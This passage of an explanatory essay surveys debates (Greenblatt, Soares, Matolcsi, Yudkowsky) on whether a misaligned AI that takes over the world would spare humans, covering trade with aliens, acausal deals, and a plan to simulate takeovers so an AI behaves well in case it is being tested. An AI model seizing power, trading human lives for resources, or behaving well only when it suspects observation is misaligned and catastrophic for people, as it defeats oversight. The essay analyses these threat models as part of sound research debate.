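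The same paper describes a gap between the values that researchers fit to models' choices and the way the models behave. A stated preference for saving lives may therefore do little to motivate a model even now, and it is even weaker evidence of what a far more capable AI would do. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in their supplement that humane behaviour during training reveals little about what an AI would do with vastly more options. The word "saved" also leaves open whether the model would be satisfied with a stored brain scan or a person it had improved, and Soares and Christiano disagree about exactly these cases. Still, the tests show that models trained on human writing can distinguish people from whales and consistently favour people, which is more than one would expect from an argument about arbitrary minds.

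### Payment from other civilisations

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them in exchange for resources. It might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans. It might also engage in acausal trade, cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but who each act on a prediction of the other. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt includes humans in other branches of history among the possible trading partners. He accepts that most agents would probably have better uses for their resources, but thinks it could be enough if a tiny fraction of them offered a modest amount. The AI would also have to care about such deals.

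Soares argued in his 2022 post on decision theory that sophisticated reasoning does not make an AI generous. A paperclip-maker keeps a bargain only if doing so gets it more paperclips. He allowed that it might scan human brains before killing everyone, in case friendly aliens later offered something for the scans. But humans would then be relying on the aliens' compassion, and he thinks most people would call what had happened to them death.

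The buyers might not want what the humans want, either. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes argued that scans would appeal to the widest range of customers. A kind buyer could rebuild people from the scans, and a curious one could keep the rebuilt people in a zoo. The AI would lose only the customers who insisted that people live on without interruption. Greenblatt replied that many of those willing to pay would want humans to get what humans want, and that keeping people physically alive would take only slightly more resources than scanning them. He said he would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something as bad to humans as killing them.

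A reader of the notes was more doubtful because the aliens would need more than general kindness. They would have to be sad about the loss of humans in particular, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for. Even so, the reader thought aliens were the most likely reason for an AI to spare people, at 5–10%, and gave deals with humans in other branches only about 1%.

### Sparing people in case it is a test

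*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) turns the idea of trade into a plan. If humans build an AI that shares their goals and go on to settle much of the universe, they should run many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI, good enough to fool an AI that has just taken over a simulated world. If that AI left the people there unharmed and altered itself so that it would let them live freely for at least a billion years, the humans outside would reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets. They would give it only two if it killed everyone but ran their brain scans in a virtual world. An AI that did not cooperate could expect, at best, a computer to run on.

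A misaligned AI that took over the real world could not be sure it was not in one of these simulations. If it spared people, it would give up something in the real world for a chance of a reward in the simulated one. It would have to commit early, before it was clever enough to tell which world it was in. Under Matolcsi's proposal, the AI would only have to predict what its judges would approve of, which is close to what AIs learn to do in training, and would not have to work out what humans most deeply want.

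The planet it gave up would matter much less to a patient AI than the delay. Matolcsi put the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in a hundred million, allowing for aliens who might claim galaxies in the meantime, and thought people would readily commit one part in ten million to rewards. If h is the chance that humans end up in control, f the share of resources they would pay, and the AI values resources linearly, it gains from the deal when

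h × f > (1 − h) × c.

With f at one part in ten million, the chance of human success would have to be above these levels:

| What the AI loses by sparing people | Chance of human success needed |
|---|---|
| One month's delay, by Ord's figures | 1 in 6,000 |
| One year's delay, by Ord's figures | 1 in 500 |
| One year's delay, with rival aliens, by Matolcsi's estimate | 1 in 11 |

Soares objected that h is not the same as a person's uncertainty about the outcome. Someone might give humanity a 20% chance because they don't know how hard the problem is, even though the answer is already practically settled. On the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, history splits into branches, and the deal depends on the share of branches in which humans succeed. If success required 75 lucky coin tosses, that share would be 2⁻⁷⁵. Even if the humans in those branches gave the AI everything they had, it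 would gain on average no more than about three stars, using Ord's highest star count. Delaying by a month would lose it at least 17 billion stars.

Matolcsi answered that human civilisations that diverged from ours 200 years ago could also give up resources to rescue us, not only those that split off today. He found it hard to believe that so many accidents of history could make so little difference to whether humans survive. Soares replied that the further back the survivors split off, the more lost civilisations they would have to rescue, and the fewer resources they would have for each.

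Soares also thought that humans would not know which AIs to reward, since one might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replied that each kind of AI would win only a fraction of the branches that humans lost. If humans divided their rewards in the same proportions, each kind would get as good a deal as if it were the only one. Soares also expected other AIs to make competing offers, and a commenter suggested that a victorious AI could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self that ruthlessness is worthwhile. Matolcsi thought that such an AI would find it hard to make a better offer than humans, because some people would give up many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI that valued resources linearly would not.

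They also disagreed about whether the simulations were necessary. Soares argued that an AI that cared about the outside world would consider how much humans would offer in total, regardless of the number of simulated copies. Matolcsi agreed that this was true of an ideal reasoner, but doubted that the first AI to take over would be one, and thought that many simulations might persuade an AI that would dismiss acausal trade. If an AI cared only about its own experiences, Soares thought it would see the scheme as a threat and ignore it, because agents that give in to threats receive more of them. Matolcsi had tried to avoid this by making sure that even an uncooperative AI would be glad to have existed.

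It is also unclear whether the humans would keep the promise. Once they were safe, 10 planets for an AI in a simulation might look like a waste, and another commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his adult money on comic books. Matolcsi thought a child who had solemnly promised a hundred-millionth of his future wealth would usually keep his word. He also acknowledges that an AI might not take hypothetical simulators seriously, and that one in a hurry to win could still kill enormous numbers of people during the takeover, since a few planets would not be worth a lower chance of winning the universe.

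While the two were negotiating the terms of a bet on the question, Soares withdrew his argument that simulators would waste their effort on AIs that never existed in reality. He accepted that a civilisation could, for instance, watch for real aliens nearby who were about to lose control of an AI. He also granted that the share of aliens who would act on something like an agreement was not vanishingly small. But he thought the plan amounted to an AI selling humans to local aliens, who might as well buy them openly. He still expected any future that people got this way to be weird rather than nice.

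Greenblatt guessed that 60% of his expectation that AIs would care slightly came from trade and 40% from the AI's own concern, though he said he didn't really know. He treats the two as related. If he became convinced that humans, on reflection, would not bother to rescue other humans who wanted to stay physically alive, he would expect both fewer offers from other civilisations and less kindness from AIs.
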